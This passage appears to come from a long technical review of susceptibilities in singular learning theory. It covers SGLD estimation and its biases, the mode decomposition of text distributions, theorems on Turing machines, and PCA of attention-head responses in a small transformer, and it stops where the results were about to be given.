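where ∂_i is the slope along direction i. This is the classical influence function divided by nβ. Flat directions dominate it. If φ and ΔL have the same slopes along two directions with curvatures 1 and 100, the flatter direction contributes 100 times as much. The pull towards w* reduces this imbalance. With the settings Baker and colleagues used, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the factor is only 10.

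The formula covers observables that have a slope at w*, such as a single weight or the loss on a single example. The population loss is different because it has no slope at its own minimum. If φ is the rise in loss when all the weights vary, the leading term vanishes and the response begins at the next order:

χ ≈ (1 / 2(nβ)²) [ −Σ_i ∂_i²ΔL / μ_i + Σ_i (∂_i ΔL / μ_i) Σ_j T_ijj / μ_j ]

The first sum involves the curvature of ΔL. The second combines the slope of ΔL with T_ijj, the third derivative of the loss that measures how the curvature in direction j changes as the weights move in direction i. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so its second sum is zero.

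The one-weight example shows the cubic effect in isolation. Let L = w² + w³/6 + w⁴/24, φ = L, ΔL = 0.5w and nβ = 30, again without the pull. The curvature at zero is 2, the third derivative is 1, and ΔL has a slope of 0.5 and no curvature. The formula gives

χ ≈ (1/1800) × (0.5/2) × (1/2) ≈ 0.00007

Without the cubic term, the loss is symmetric around w = 0 and χ is zero. The cubic term makes the loss rise more gently for negative w, so random draws reach further on that side and high losses occur more often there. The data shift favours negative w and therefore raises the average loss.

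Differences in curvature between tokens can produce a structured response matrix without any cubic term. In the sign example, the loss was purely quadratic, yet the two tokens had susceptibilities of −0.00028 and +0.00028. Elliott and Murfet therefore infer too much when they regard the structured responses that Baker and colleagues measured as direct evidence of a nonzero cubic term. They concentrate on the cubic part and set the first sum aside because it averages to zero over the training data, but the second sum also averages to zero, since the slopes of the individual token losses cancel at a minimum.

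The cubic part is also sensitive to the sampling settings. If we add the pull γ = 300 to the one-weight example, χ changes from about 0.00007 to about −0.0000013. The strong pull makes the random draws almost symmetric around zero. At equal distances from zero, the loss is higher for positive w, so high losses now go with positive w and χ changes sign. The curvature part also shrinks, but it keeps its sign. The terms "support" and "suppression" are therefore easier to justify for the curvature part than for the cubic part.

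The same example clarifies the link with complexity. When the data shift, the LLC estimate changes for two reasons, because the posterior moves and because the estimate now uses the new loss:

dλ̂/dh = (nβ)² χ + nβ ( ⟨ΔL⟩ − ΔL(w*) )

Only the first term contains the susceptibility. Without the pull, the two terms are about +0.06 and −0.06, and they cancel to leading order because every regular model with one weight has an LLC of 1/2, whatever its data. So a nonzero susceptibility shows that the loss and the data shift are related near w*, but not that the network's complexity would change.

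Ji and colleagues measure how far a component's loss departs from a quadratic. They draw weights from the normal distribution implied by the quadratic part alone, without using SGLD, and compare the actual loss at those weights with its quadratic approximation. In a two-layer transformer whose curvatures they could compute, the average of the quadratic part came within 2% of its theoretical value. Because the draws are symmetric, cubic terms cancel when the difference between the actual loss and the approximation is averaged, so the first correction they find is quartic. This correction describes the typical rise in loss, but not the lopsidedness that contributes to a susceptibility.

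### When the curvature is zero

In a singular model, the curvature matrix, or Hessian, has no inverse, so the formulas above break down. Elliott and Murfet begin by separating the directions. Near w* there are coordinates a and b in which

L = L(w*) + ½ Σ_i μ_i a_i² + g(b)

where g has no quadratic part. The Laplace expansion still works for a. For b, singular learning theory uses a resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates after which g is locally a product of powers of the coordinates.

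In a regular model with d weights, nβ times the average rise in loss approaches d/2. Watanabe proved that in a singular model it approaches another number λ, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). This is the theoretical quantity that the LLC estimates. One can find it from the integral

ζ(z) = ∫ (L(w) − L(w*))^z π(w) dw

where π is the prior, the distribution over weights before any data. As z decreases below zero, the integrand grows ever faster near the minimum, until the integral becomes infinite at z = −λ. For a single weight with loss w⁴, the integrand behaves like |w|^(4z), whose integral near zero is finite only if z is above −1/4. The RLCT is therefore 1/4, compared with 1/2 for w². In this case the limit is exact, since the average of nβw⁴ under a posterior proportional to exp(−nβw⁴) is 1/4 at every nβ.

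The RLCT also affects how much posterior probability each solution gets. *Patterning* (2026) points out that among solutions with equal loss, the one with the lower LLC is more probable, because each solution has a penalty of λ log n. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1/2 in λ, the odds are about 100 to 1, ignoring smaller terms. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, show that two algorithms computing the same function can have different local geometries. A Bayesian posterior can therefore distinguish between algorithms whose outputs are identical.

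The loss L = w⁴, with φ = w and ΔL = 0.5w, shows how a singular model responds to a data shift. L has no curvature at w = 0, so the influence function is undefined. The minimum of the shifted loss is at −½h^(1/3), which moves infinitely fast at h = 0, but the posterior average moves at a finite rate. At nβ = 30 the susceptibility is about −0.031, almost four times as large as for L = w². As nβ grows, the susceptibility shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nβ), more slowly than the 1/nβ rate for L = w².

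### Theorems and analogies

The covariance identity and Watanabe's limit have both been proved for singular and regular models. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) proves that features of a program produce specific patterns in its component susceptibilities. It proves this for Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of instructions, with uncertainty added to the instructions so that they can vary smoothly. These theorems hold for both squared-error loss and the log loss that language models use, but their conclusions extend to transformers only by analogy.

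Elliott and Murfet prove the expansion with the cubic term only for regular models. For singular models, they carry over the principle that an observable reveals finer features of the loss if it vanishes on the whole set of minima. The rise in the full loss vanishes there, but the component loss does so only within the slice where all other weights are frozen. For this case, they refer to a geometric treatment that is still in preparation. They give no singular formula for how a head's response to a token depends on the shape of the loss.

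The claim that flat directions dominate the covariance does not always hold for exactly flat ones. If all the best settings of the weights make the same predictions, the loss on each token is constant along the set of minima. Moving along that set then contributes nothing to the covariance, however far the weights move, and only nearly flat directions can dominate. The best settings all make the same predictions if one of them reproduces the true data distribution exactly, but that is an unrealistic assumption for a language model trained on web text.

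The theory also assumes that w* is a minimum of the population loss, but training only stops near one. In the one-weight example with the cubic term and γ = 300, suppose the trained weight lies 0.001 to the right of the true minimum, about a fiftieth of the posterior's standard deviation. The loss then has a slight slope where the posterior is centred, so the influence-function term returns and contributes about −0.0000023, more than the entire cubic effect.

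## Estimating susceptibilities by sampling weights

The covariance formula requires averages over the local posterior, and nobody can calculate these averages exactly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers approximate them by running SGLD, a random walk that starts at w* and visits probable weight settings more often than improbable ones, and averaging over the settings it visits.

### Two random walks

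For a component with weights v, Elliott and Murfet write one step of the walk as

v_{t+1} = v_t − (ε/2) [ nβ ∇L_m(u*, v_t) + γ (v_t − v*) ] + η_t

∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of m texts. Subtracting it moves the weights towards lower loss, and the next term pulls them back towards their trained values v*. The last term, η_t, is random noise with variance ε in each weight, where ε is the step size. The pull and the noise are additions to ordinary gradient descent. With very small steps, they make the walk spend time in each region roughly in proportion to its probability under the local posterior.

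Estimating the susceptibility of one attention head to one token takes three stages:

1. Start at w* and run the walk on the head's weights while all other weights stay frozen. At each recorded position, or draw, compute K, the rise in the overall loss above its trained value, and D, the loss on the token minus the overall loss.
2. Return to w*, run a second walk on all the weights, and record the same difference, now called D′.
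3. Combine the averages: χ̂ = −mean(K·D) + mean(K) · mean(D′).

The first walk supplies the component loss. The second is needed because a shift in the data changes the posterior over all the weights, including those outside the head. One full walk is enough for all the heads, but each head needs its own restricted walk.

Suppose three draws for a head raise the overall loss by K = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, while the loss on a rare token exceeds the overall loss by D = 2.00, 2.06 and 2.03. The average of K·D is 0.0408, and the average of K is 0.02. If the full walk gives an average D′ of 2.05, the estimate is −0.0408 + 0.02 × 2.05 = 0.0002. With an average D′ of 2.03, it would be −0.0002. The estimate is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a 1% error in one average can reverse its sign.

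Baker and colleagues used γ = 300, nβ = 30 and ε = 0.001. For whole datasets, they ran four walks of 200 draws each, with batches of 64 texts, and averaged the results. For per-token values, they used 100 draws and batches of 16. At nβ = 30, weights that raise the loss by 0.01 are about three-quarters as probable as w*, and weights that raise it by 0.1 are about one-twentieth as probable, before accounting for the pull. Adding tokens takes little extra compute because the network predicts the next token at every position of a text in one pass. From 160 texts per dataset, Baker and colleagues obtained about 163,000 per-token values for each head.

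### Standardising columns and centring rows

The estimator leaves out Z_C/Z, the factor that differs between heads but is the same for every token. Standardising a column, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, exactly removes the effect of this omission. If a head's susceptibilities to three tokens are 1, 2 and 3, and leaving out the factor makes the estimates 10, 20 and 30, both sets standardise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

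Standardisation works because each column concerns a single component. An observable that summed the losses of two components would contain two different factors, and no single rescaling could remove both. But standardisation also removes real differences in how strongly heads respond. A head that hardly responds to anything ends up with the same spread as the others, so its column may consist mostly of magnified sampling noise.

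*Towards Spectroscopy* adds a second step, subtracting each row's mean across heads from that row. This removes any response to a token that all heads share equally, which would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. The paper treats this step as equivalent to removing the first principal component, the pattern that accounts for the most variance. The two are exactly equivalent only if every head contributes equally to that pattern.

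Centring the rows also removes much of the error that comes from mean(D′). This error enters the estimate for every head in proportion to the head's mean(K), so it can look like a response that all heads share. Centring removes the real shared response along with it.

But centring can also make heads seem to respond in opposite directions when they don't. Suppose eight of 16 heads have a standardised response of 2 to some token and the other eight have a response of 0. The row mean is 1, so the centred values are +1 and −1. The second group now seems to respond in the opposite direction, although it didn't respond at all. After centring, the sign shows only whether a head's response is above or below the row mean, so two groups with opposite signs are not necessarily working against each other.

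### What it costs

Baker and colleagues estimate that the time for one checkpoint grows in proportion to

mC(T + kF)

where m is the number of components, C is the number of draws (around 100), T is the time for one training step, k is the number of probe datasets and F is the time for one forward pass, which computes predictions without updating the weights. The factor m is the main obstacle to using larger models, because every component needs a separate walk. Ablation also requires separate forward passes for every component, but no sampling.

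For the small transformer, computing whole-dataset susceptibilities at 29 checkpoints took ten A100 GPUs about 20 hours. Computing per-token values for four separately trained copies, at one checkpoint each, took 16 GPUs about 50 hours. Baker and colleagues also ran the method on all 384 heads of Pythia-410M for about $2,000 (roughly $5 per head) and all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B for about $5,000 (roughly $13 per head), using one checkpoint of each model. They usually space checkpoints logarithmically, and the full analysis then costs about as much as training the model.

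The formula counts one training step per draw, which is too few for the larger models. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, the walk took 55 to 200 steps between draws, depending on the model, so the term T has to be multiplied by that number. The runs used 16 to 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days. Baker and colleagues see no practical barrier to using the method on models with 10 billion weights, and suggest that sampling only some of the heads might suffice. These amounts of compute are small by AI developers' standards, so accuracy is a more serious concern than compute.

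### Errors from the random walk

Baker and colleagues call the quality of the sampling the main limitation of their method, and they say that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood". Part of the effect is easy to calculate for a quadratic loss. Along a direction with curvature μ, the local posterior has variance 1/P, where P = nβμ + γ. A walk with step size ε, if it computes the gradient exactly, has the variance

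1 / [ P (1 − εP/4) ]

The walk therefore spreads too widely, and the error is largest in steep directions. At the settings for the small transformer, the formula gives:

| Curvature μ | Intended standard deviation | Standard deviation of the walk | Correlation between successive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.042 | −0.65 |

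Above a curvature of about 123, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it started from, and the walk never settles. Standardisation can't correct this kind of error, because the error depends on curvature and so changes which directions contribute most to a covariance, and the balance between directions differs between heads and between tokens. The size of the error in practice depends on the network's curvatures. Random batches make the gradient noisy and spread the walk further. Elliott and Murfet cite a 2016 analysis by Sebastian Vollmer, Konstantinos Zygalakis and Yee Whye Teh, who proved that SGLD with a constant step size keeps some bias however long it runs.

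Smaller steps reduce the bias but make successive positions more alike. Even at ε = 0.001, neighbouring positions in a flat direction have a correlation of 0.85. If researchers record every step, 200 draws estimate the average position in that direction about as precisely as 16 independent draws would. Running four walks raises the equivalent to about 64 independent draws. Baker and colleagues concede that this is only a partial remedy. Extra walks also don't reduce the bias, because they all have the same step size and start at the same point.

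*Towards Spectroscopy* addresses both problems. It uses a step size of 0.00001, a hundredth of the earlier value, and leaves many steps between draws. It also takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large. The paper keeps γ at 300 but lowers nβ to 3 for models of up to 160 million weights and to 10 for the two largest. The pull towards w* outweighs the loss in any direction whose curvature μ is below γ/nβ. This threshold is 10 for the small transformer and 100 for Pythia-14M, so differences between the response matrices of two models may come partly from the sampler.

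The constant γ is also a problem for scaling. At γ = 300, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain has a standard deviation of 0.058 in a model of any size. Individual weights tend to be smaller in larger networks, so the same random movement disturbs a larger network more. This is consistent with the trouble Ji and colleagues had sampling Pythia-1B. The restricted walks reduce the disturbance by freezing everything outside one head, but in the full walk every weight moves. *Towards Spectroscopy* lists the difficulty of sampling in higher dimensions as one possible reason why larger models yielded fewer clusters of tokens.

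### Checks on the estimates

Baker and colleagues found close agreement between per-token averages and whole-dataset estimates, which is some reassurance about random error. The two sets of estimates used different numbers of draws and different batch sizes, so pure noise would not have matched so well. Individual entries agree less closely. For head 0:1 on computer code, the scaled per-token average was −0.040, whereas the whole-dataset estimate was between −0.05 and −0.06. But for head 0:0, the average of 0.016 fell within the whole-dataset range of 0.01 to 0.02. Both sets used the same γ, nβ and step size, so comparing them can't detect any bias that these settings cause.

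A stronger check is to compare the sampler's estimates with known values. Lau and colleagues did this for the LLC in deep linear networks, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* cites a 2025 benchmark by Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland as further evidence that the approach recovers the local geometry of the loss. Both studies come from researchers who developed these methods. An independent study by Ji and colleagues reported much less favourable results for a billion-weight transformer. Even accurate LLC estimates would not show that susceptibility estimates are accurate. The LLC depends on the average rise in loss, but a susceptibility depends on the small difference between two averages, which noise or bias can overwhelm more easily.

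The most informative test would be to re-estimate a response matrix with several values of γ, nβ and ε and see which groups of heads still appear. Baker and colleagues found the same separation of the induction circuit in four independently trained networks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but this result doesn't show that the separation would appear with other settings.

### From a sample of text to the whole distribution

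Even a perfect sampler would use the loss on a finite sample of text in place of the expected loss. Elliott and Murfet's convergence theorem shows that the estimator is still consistent in the limit where nβ grows and β goes to zero. Under a stronger condition on the tails of the data, its average error also goes to zero. The theorem applies to the version of the susceptibility that researchers estimate, which omits the factor Z_C/Z.

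β must go to zero to control the effect of random differences between the sample and the population. Where most of the posterior probability lies, nβ times the excess loss is of order one, and sampling differences change the exponent by an amount proportional to √β. If β stayed at 1, this amount would not shrink as the sample grew.

The proof also assumes that the weights lie in a bounded region and that the loss is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Analyticity excludes networks with ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero. The logarithm of the ratio between the true and predicted probabilities and the shift in the data must both have finite fourth moments, so that extreme examples do not dominate.

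The observable must also have what Elliott and Murfet call relatively finite variance. For the component loss, this roughly means that two settings of the weights that do almost equally well on average also make almost the same prediction on each example. This can fail when no setting reproduces the true distribution, because two equally good approximations may then make different mistakes. The condition is more likely to hold close to w* than across the whole space of weights.

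The theorem is also limited because it shows only that the absolute difference goes to zero. Susceptibilities of the component loss go to zero in the same limit, so an estimate could satisfy the theorem and still have a large error relative to the true value. The proof does show that the leading terms of the separate averages agree, but most of those terms cancel in the covariance.

The sample loss differs from the population loss by an amount of order 1/√n. Baker and colleagues drew on a million texts, so the difference in their experiments is about 0.001. Multiplying by the fixed value nβ = 30 gives a change of about 0.03 in the exponent, which alters the posterior probabilities by only a few per cent. The choice between sample and population loss therefore probably matters much less than the errors of the random walk.

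### The posterior and ordinary training

Trained weights are only near a minimum, not exactly at one. Elliott and Murfet point out that this is the case in every application of singular learning theory to neural networks, but the difference could still cause problems.

If the loss still has a slope g along some direction at w*, the centre of a quadratic posterior is a distance nβg/(nβμ + γ) from w*. With a slope of 0.1, no curvature and the settings for the small transformer, this distance is 0.01, about a sixth of the posterior's standard deviation in that direction. So a strong pull keeps the walk near the trained network even if training stopped early, but the measurement then reflects the pull more and the shape of the loss less.

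A remaining slope affects the estimate in another way. Subtracting a constant from the observable doesn't change an ordinary covariance, but it does change this estimate, because the two averages of D come from different walks. If the loss at w* is higher than at a nearby minimum by c, then K is too low by c at every draw, which changes the estimate by c times the difference between mean(D) and mean(D′).

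The broader objection is that nobody trains language models by drawing weights from a posterior. Ordinary training follows one path, and where it ends depends on the optimiser, the order of the batches and when training stops. The local posterior contains none of this history. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* studies the network by substituting the posterior around a checkpoint, which it calls the "local Bayesian model". The justification is mostly empirical, because earlier work with the same substitute recovered known geometry and gave useful descriptions of trained networks.

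That record supports susceptibilities as descriptions of the network at w*. It gives weaker support to predictions about what different training data would have produced, because testing those requires retraining. The same study ran one such test on a transformer trained on random grids containing a connected path. The susceptibilities suggested that grids with fewer occupied sites would make the path easier to learn. Retraining on mixtures with more of these grids made the model learn to produce connected paths faster, and mixtures with fewer of them slowed it down.

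The result confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. For a small shift h, the theory predicts that the posterior average of an observable changes by nβχh. The change in any one retrained network also depends on randomness in its training, so a quantitative test would have to compare this prediction with the average change over many retrained networks.

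## Why patterns in data and parts of a program should appear in the response matrix

To read structure from a response matrix, even an exact one, researchers must assume that regularities in text, and the parts of a network that handle them, leave a recognisable pattern in its entries. One argument for this assumption uses linear algebra to break a text distribution into patterns and express every susceptibility in terms of them. There are also theorems about small programs whose internal structure is known in advance, so researchers can check whether that structure appears in the matrix.

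### Patterns as modes

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, start from the table of probabilities q(y | x), with a column for each context x and a row for each continuation y. They use a singular value decomposition (SVD) to write this table as a sum of simple tables, which they call modes. Each mode is the product of a list of weights for the contexts, a list of weights for the continuations, and a positive number, the singular value, which sets the mode's size.

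Suppose a sentence can end in two equally common contexts, a and b, and that the next token is either a capitalised word W or a newline N:

| | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| N | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This table has two modes. The shared mode has singular value 1 and contributes 0.5 to every entry. The contrast mode has singular value 0.8 and adds 0.4 to the entries for a with W and b with N, and subtracts 0.4 from the other two. The first entry is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

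A plain SVD gives rare and common contexts the same weight. Chen and Murfet correct for this by multiplying each column by √q(x), the square root of the context's frequency. Here both contexts have frequency ½, so the singular values shrink by a factor of √2, to about 0.71 and 0.57, and the modes stay the same. If a were much more common than b, the modes would change too.

The simplest mode is an absolute bigram, in which x always leads to y and nothing else does. Its weighted singular value is √q(x), which is 0.01 for a pair with frequency 1 in 10,000. A collective bigram is a set of contexts that all lead to the same y, which follows no other context. Its weighted singular value is √q(y). Chen and Murfet's formula also multiplies this by the square root of the number of contexts, which must be a mistake, because the squares of the weighted singular values can't add up to more than 1.

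Chen and Murfet decomposed tables of token sequences from the Pile, a large open collection of training text. One mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". Another links unclosed brackets, such as "(ii" and "(v", to a closing bracket. In these and many other modes, a single continuation dominates and many contexts share the same largest weight, much as in a collective bigram.

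However, these tables are not weighted by how often each context occurs, so their singular values mostly reflect how many different contexts fit a pattern. The "to" mode's singular value of 46.18 is what about 2,100 contexts that always lead to "to" would produce, however rare those contexts were. The examples make it plausible that modes are recognisable patterns, but these modes are not the frequency-weighted ones that the theory uses.

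### From modes to susceptibilities

Write v_α(x) for the weight of context x in mode α, and u_β(y) for the weight of continuation y in mode β. In the example, v is 1 for both contexts in the shared mode, and +1 for a and −1 for b in the contrast mode. The continuation weights are ±0.71. *Towards Spectroscopy* defines the propensity of a token y in context x as

s_αβ(xy) = v_α(x) u_β(y)

(For α = β, Chen and Murfet use the same word for this product divided by the singular value.) The mixed pairs, with α ≠ β, are necessary because the modes alone cannot describe every function of x and y. With the mixed pairs included, any such function is a weighted sum of propensities. This applies to the network's loss on each token:

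ℓ_xy(w) = Σ s_αβ(xy) Φ_αβ(w)

Φ_αβ(w) is the part of the loss that lies along the mode pair (α, β). It depends on the weights and not on the token, whereas the propensity depends on the token and not on the weights. Substituting this sum into χ_xy = −Cov[φ, ℓ_xy − L] gives

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

where χ_αβ = −Cov[φ, Φ_αβ] is the response to a mode pair and χ̄ = −Cov[φ, L] is the same for every token. The population loss works out as L = Σ σ_α Φ_αα, where σ_α is the weighted singular value of mode α, so χ̄ = Σ σ_α χ_αα.

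For a head that responds only to the contrast mode, with a response of −1, χ̄ is −0.57. W after a and N after b both have a susceptibility of −0.71 + 0.57 = −0.14, and the two unexpected continuations have 0.71 + 0.57 = 1.27. The expected continuations make up 90% of the data, so the susceptibilities average to zero, as they must. The two expected cases share neither a context nor a next token, but the head responds to them identically because both fit the contrast.

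The same algebra factorises the whole response matrix. Averaging the formula over probe distribution d gives, for head j,

X_dj = Σ ( average of s_αβ over d − average of s_αβ over the training data ) × χ_αβ for head j

or X = CP in matrix form. C (here a matrix, not a component) relates the probe distributions to the mode pairs, and P relates the mode pairs to the heads. For example, if a probe dataset always had W after a and N after b, its row of C would be zero except for the contrast mode, where it would be 0.71 − 0.57 = 0.14. Such a dataset would test the contrast mode and nothing else. Baker and colleagues give this factorisation as their reason for applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the response matrix: if heads respond strongly to only a few mode pairs, a few components should capture most of X.

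### What makes two tokens alike

*Towards Spectroscopy* draws two conclusions from the decomposition. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar propensities, and therefore similar susceptibilities. If two tokens differ only in modes the network hasn't learned, their difference should disappear from the response matrix.

The first conclusion depends on the network as well as the data. The complete lists of propensities for two different context–token pairs are always at right angles, however similar the pairs seem to a reader. In the example, each of the four pairs has four propensities of ±0.71, and every pair is at distance 2 from every other. Pairs can be close only if we ignore some modes. *Towards Spectroscopy* does so informally, by comparing pairs on the modes above a cutoff. In the response matrix, this selection has to come from the network responding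 weakly to most mode pairs. Clusters of tokens are therefore evidence about P, but we can't use the theory to predict them from the text alone.

The second conclusion holds only if the network also has no response to any of the relevant mixed pairs. A network that ignores context treats a and b alike, so it has no response to the contrast mode. But it may still respond to the mixed pair that combines the shared context pattern with the contrast between W and N, and its heads would then separate W from N.

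Modes also divide the data differently from mechanisms. In an idealised induction pattern, the context always determines that some earlier token v must come next, and v occurs nowhere else. The contexts that lead to each v form a separate collective bigram. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, the single rule "repeat what came next last time" becomes as many as 5,000 small modes. An induction head can treat them all alike because its mechanism doesn't depend on which token it copies. So if induction appears as one pattern in a response matrix, the grouping comes from the network rather than the data.

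Nobody can check any of this directly on real text, because computing the modes requires the full distribution q(y | x), and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens allows 125 billion three-token contexts. Even if someone knew the distribution, the SVD might not separate its patterns. Two absolute bigrams with the same frequency have the same singular value, so their sum and difference are equally valid modes. PCA has a similar weakness. For any invertible matrix R, X = CP can also be written as (CR)(R⁻¹P), so X doesn't determine its factors. PCA chooses orthogonal components that explain as much variance as possible, and each may mix several modes.

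Low rank is even weaker evidence for modules. Suppose the columns for 16 heads are mixtures of the same two response patterns, in proportions that range evenly from all of one to all of the other. The matrix has rank two, but the heads don't divide naturally into groups. To support a claim about modules, researchers also need to show that the heads fall into separate groups rather than along a continuum.

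### Coarse-graining by singular values

Discarding the modes with small singular values gives a simplified version of the text. In the example, removing the contrast mode leaves W and N each with a probability of 0.5 after either context, which preserves the overall frequencies but removes the effect of context. By a standard theorem, no other table of the same rank is closer to the original in frequency-weighted squared error. The error equals the sum of the squared dropped singular values, here 0.57² = 0.32. Discarding modes is coarse-graining in the sense that it keeps broad, frequent regularities and removes finer ones.

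A truncated table can contain negative "probabilities", so Chen and Murfet instead use a valid probability distribution built from the retained modes. They choose the one that adds least to the log loss when it replaces the original distribution, and call it the effective true distribution.

A mode's singular value is a poor guide to its importance, though. The absolute bigram with a singular value of 0.01 would be among the first dropped, even if it were a password or a rare but dangerous instruction. The thousands of modes that make up an induction rule would also be dropped one at a time, starting with those for the rarest tokens, although the rule is the same for every token.

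Chen and Murfet argue that sampling coarse-grains the data anyway. They compare two SGLD walks that use the same random noise, one with gradients from the real text and the other from the effective distribution. If the two gradients never differ by more than A, the distance between the walks stays below roughly A / (γ/nβ − M), where M is the largest curvature of the loss. The walks, and the LLC estimates computed from them, then hardly depend on the small modes. Lowering nβ tightens the bound, which fits their description of the inverse temperature as a way to adjust the measurement's resolution.

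The theorem requires M to be below γ/nβ, which means that the pull towards the trained weights has to outweigh the loss in every direction. A strong pull would make the two walks similar anyway. The theorem also assumes that the gradients differ little, and Chen and Murfet motivate this by a network's limited capacity to memorise rare pairs. They also note that their proof may need large batches, whereas SGLD is useful because it works with small ones.

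### Programs with a known structure

We can read off the parts of a program and compare them with the response matrix. A Turing machine's table specifies what to write, which state to enter and which way to move for each combination of symbol and internal state. Murfet and Troiani replace each entry with a probability distribution. An ordinary program is then a point in the space of such tables where every entry is certain, and nearby points are programs that occasionally make mistakes.

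*Interpretability for Turing Machines* uses a simple task. The input is a string of As and Bs or a string of 0s and 1s, and the program must accept it if it contains an A or a 0. The programs read from left to right without writing, so only the next state can vary. Each program has an initial state, two intermediate states s₁ and s₂, an accept state and a reject state. The inputs are the 28 strings of one to three symbols. A component is the table entry for one symbol in one of the three non-final states, which gives 15 components and a 28 × 15 response matrix. The loss in the theorems is the average of h_x², where h_x is the probability of a wrong answer on input x. This loss is zero for any correct program.

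The first theorem concerns path-separable programs. In such a program, once a run has left the initial state, accepted inputs pass only through one set of states and rejected inputs only through another. Take an accepted input x and a component C that belongs to a state on the reject side. The run never uses that entry, so h_x stays at zero however much the entry varies. Since the component loss φ_C freezes everything else, the average of φ_C h_x² is zero, and the covariance formula reduces to

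χ = ⟨φ_C⟩⟨h_x²⟩ + Cov[φ_C, H]

where H is the overall loss. In this block of the matrix, each column is a multiple of one fixed list, the values of ⟨h_x²⟩, plus a constant. All its columns are therefore combinations of two lists, and the rank is at most two. The same holds for rejected inputs and components on the accept side.

The input affects these entries only through the baseline from varying the whole program at once, so the low rank suggests that the component is not involved in processing those inputs. Standardising the columns preserves the bound, but subtracting row means, as *Towards Spectroscopy* does, can raise it to three.

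To test the theorem, the study enumerated all 30.5 billion possible tables. About 19 million solve the task, or 38,019 if programs that differ only in unused entries are counted as one. The study tried all four ways of assigning s₁ and s₂ to the accept and reject sides. Every path-separable program satisfied the bound, as the theorem requires, and no other program satisfied it in both blocks under any assignment. This converse is unproven and was observed on only one task, but it had no exceptions among the 38,019 programs. Noise is an unlikely explanation because, in the blocks that exceeded the bound, the third singular value was typically about half the size of the first.

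Single blocks were less reliable. With s₁ on the accept side and s₂ on the reject side, the block for rejected inputs had rank two in most programs, whether or not they were separable. Path separation is also a modest kind of modularity. A separable program effectively makes its decision in the initial state, and later states only carry the result to the end.

### Two copies of a subroutine

One program is closer to what people usually mean by modular. Its controller identifies the alphabet and then runs one of two equivalent subroutines, s₁ to look for an A or s₂ to look for a 0. Each subroutine handles both accepted and rejected inputs, so the program is not path-separable, and when s₁ and s₂ are on opposite sides, both blocks have rank three.

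Dividing the strings and table entries by alphabet instead does give low rank. Strings of letters never contain digits, so they never use the table entries for 0 and 1. By the same proof, the block that pairs letter strings with digit entries has rank at most two, as does the block that pairs digit strings with letter entries. But the same bounds hold for a program that uses one routine for both alphabets, because it too has separate table entries for A and 0. The low rank reflects how the table is organised and doesn't show whether there are two subroutines. A block that pairs letter strings with every entry of s₂ would be more informative, since the controller never sends letters there.

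*Interpretability for Turing Machines* uses a second theorem to detect the equivalence of the subroutines. Exchanging A with 0, B with 1 and s₁ with s₂ leaves the controller's table unchanged. If the exchange also leaves the prior and the input frequencies unchanged, and the simulation treats all table entries alike, then the posterior is unchanged too. Covariances must therefore agree after relabelling, so the block for letter strings and letter entries is a relabelled copy of the block for digit strings and digit entries. For example, the response of the entry "A in state s₁" to the string BA equals the response of the entry "0 in state s₂" to the string 10.

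The study measured departures from this symmetry on a scale from 0 to 1. The controller scored 0.016 for the full exchange and 0.253 for exchanging the symbols without the states. A program that treats A exactly like 0 and B exactly like 1 in every state scored 0.297 for the full exchange and 0.040 for exchanging only the symbols. So matching blocks alone don't show that a program has two subroutines, because one shared routine also produces them, but with a different correspondence between states.

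### The distance from trained networks

Most of the experiments on the whole set of programs used a simulation that violates one of the symmetry theorem's assumptions, but the predicted symmetries still appeared approximately. This is encouraging for other systems that don't fully meet the assumptions. The inverse temperature β also affected how much structure was visible. One group of programs separated from the rest between β = 1 and β = 30, and some finer groups appeared only at β = 1,000.

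PCA also found path separation without anyone specifying the sides. The first principal component correlated at −0.97 with the share of steps that programs spent on the wrong side. However, this analysis compared thousands of solutions to the same task, whereas someone studying a language model usually has one network, or a few copies of it. Within a single program, the rank test required knowing which inputs to group and trying every division of the states. Even the 16 heads of the small transformer can be split into two groups in 32,767 ways, and text has no accept and reject labels for dividing the rows.

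The proofs depend on exact zeros. A program either uses a table entry or it doesn't, and in the path-separable blocks the third singular value was less than a ten-millionth of the first. In a transformer, every head adds something to the residual stream at every position, so even a head that is irrelevant to some text will usually have a slight effect on the loss there. The head's block would have full rank, and researchers would have to decide how small a singular value must be to count as zero.

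## Groups of attention heads in a small language model

Any method for finding groups of attention heads in a transformer has to work with small effects. Baker and colleagues chose a standard statistical method that can, and applied it to the two-layer transformer whose induction circuit researchers had already traced.

### The experiment

The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens, each with its context, from each of their datasets, which included computer code, patents, legal opinions, emails and mathematics problems. For each token, they estimated the susceptibility of all 16 heads at the end of training. They then built a response matrix for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each of the layer's eight heads, and standardised the columns. Prompted by the factorisation X = CP, they used PCA to find patterns in these matrices.

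PCA treats each row as a point in a space with one axis per head. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction in which the points spread out most. PC2 is the direction at right angles to PC1 in which they spread out most, and so on. A head's loading on a component is its weight in that direction, and a token's score is its position along it.

If a layer had only two heads, and their standardised susceptibilities had a correlation of 0.98, PC1 would be proportional to their sum and account for 99% of the variance. PC2 would be proportional to their difference and account for the remaining 1%. A small PC2 therefore means that the heads respond alike to most tokens, but the difference between them could still be systematic.

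The results for the real network were:

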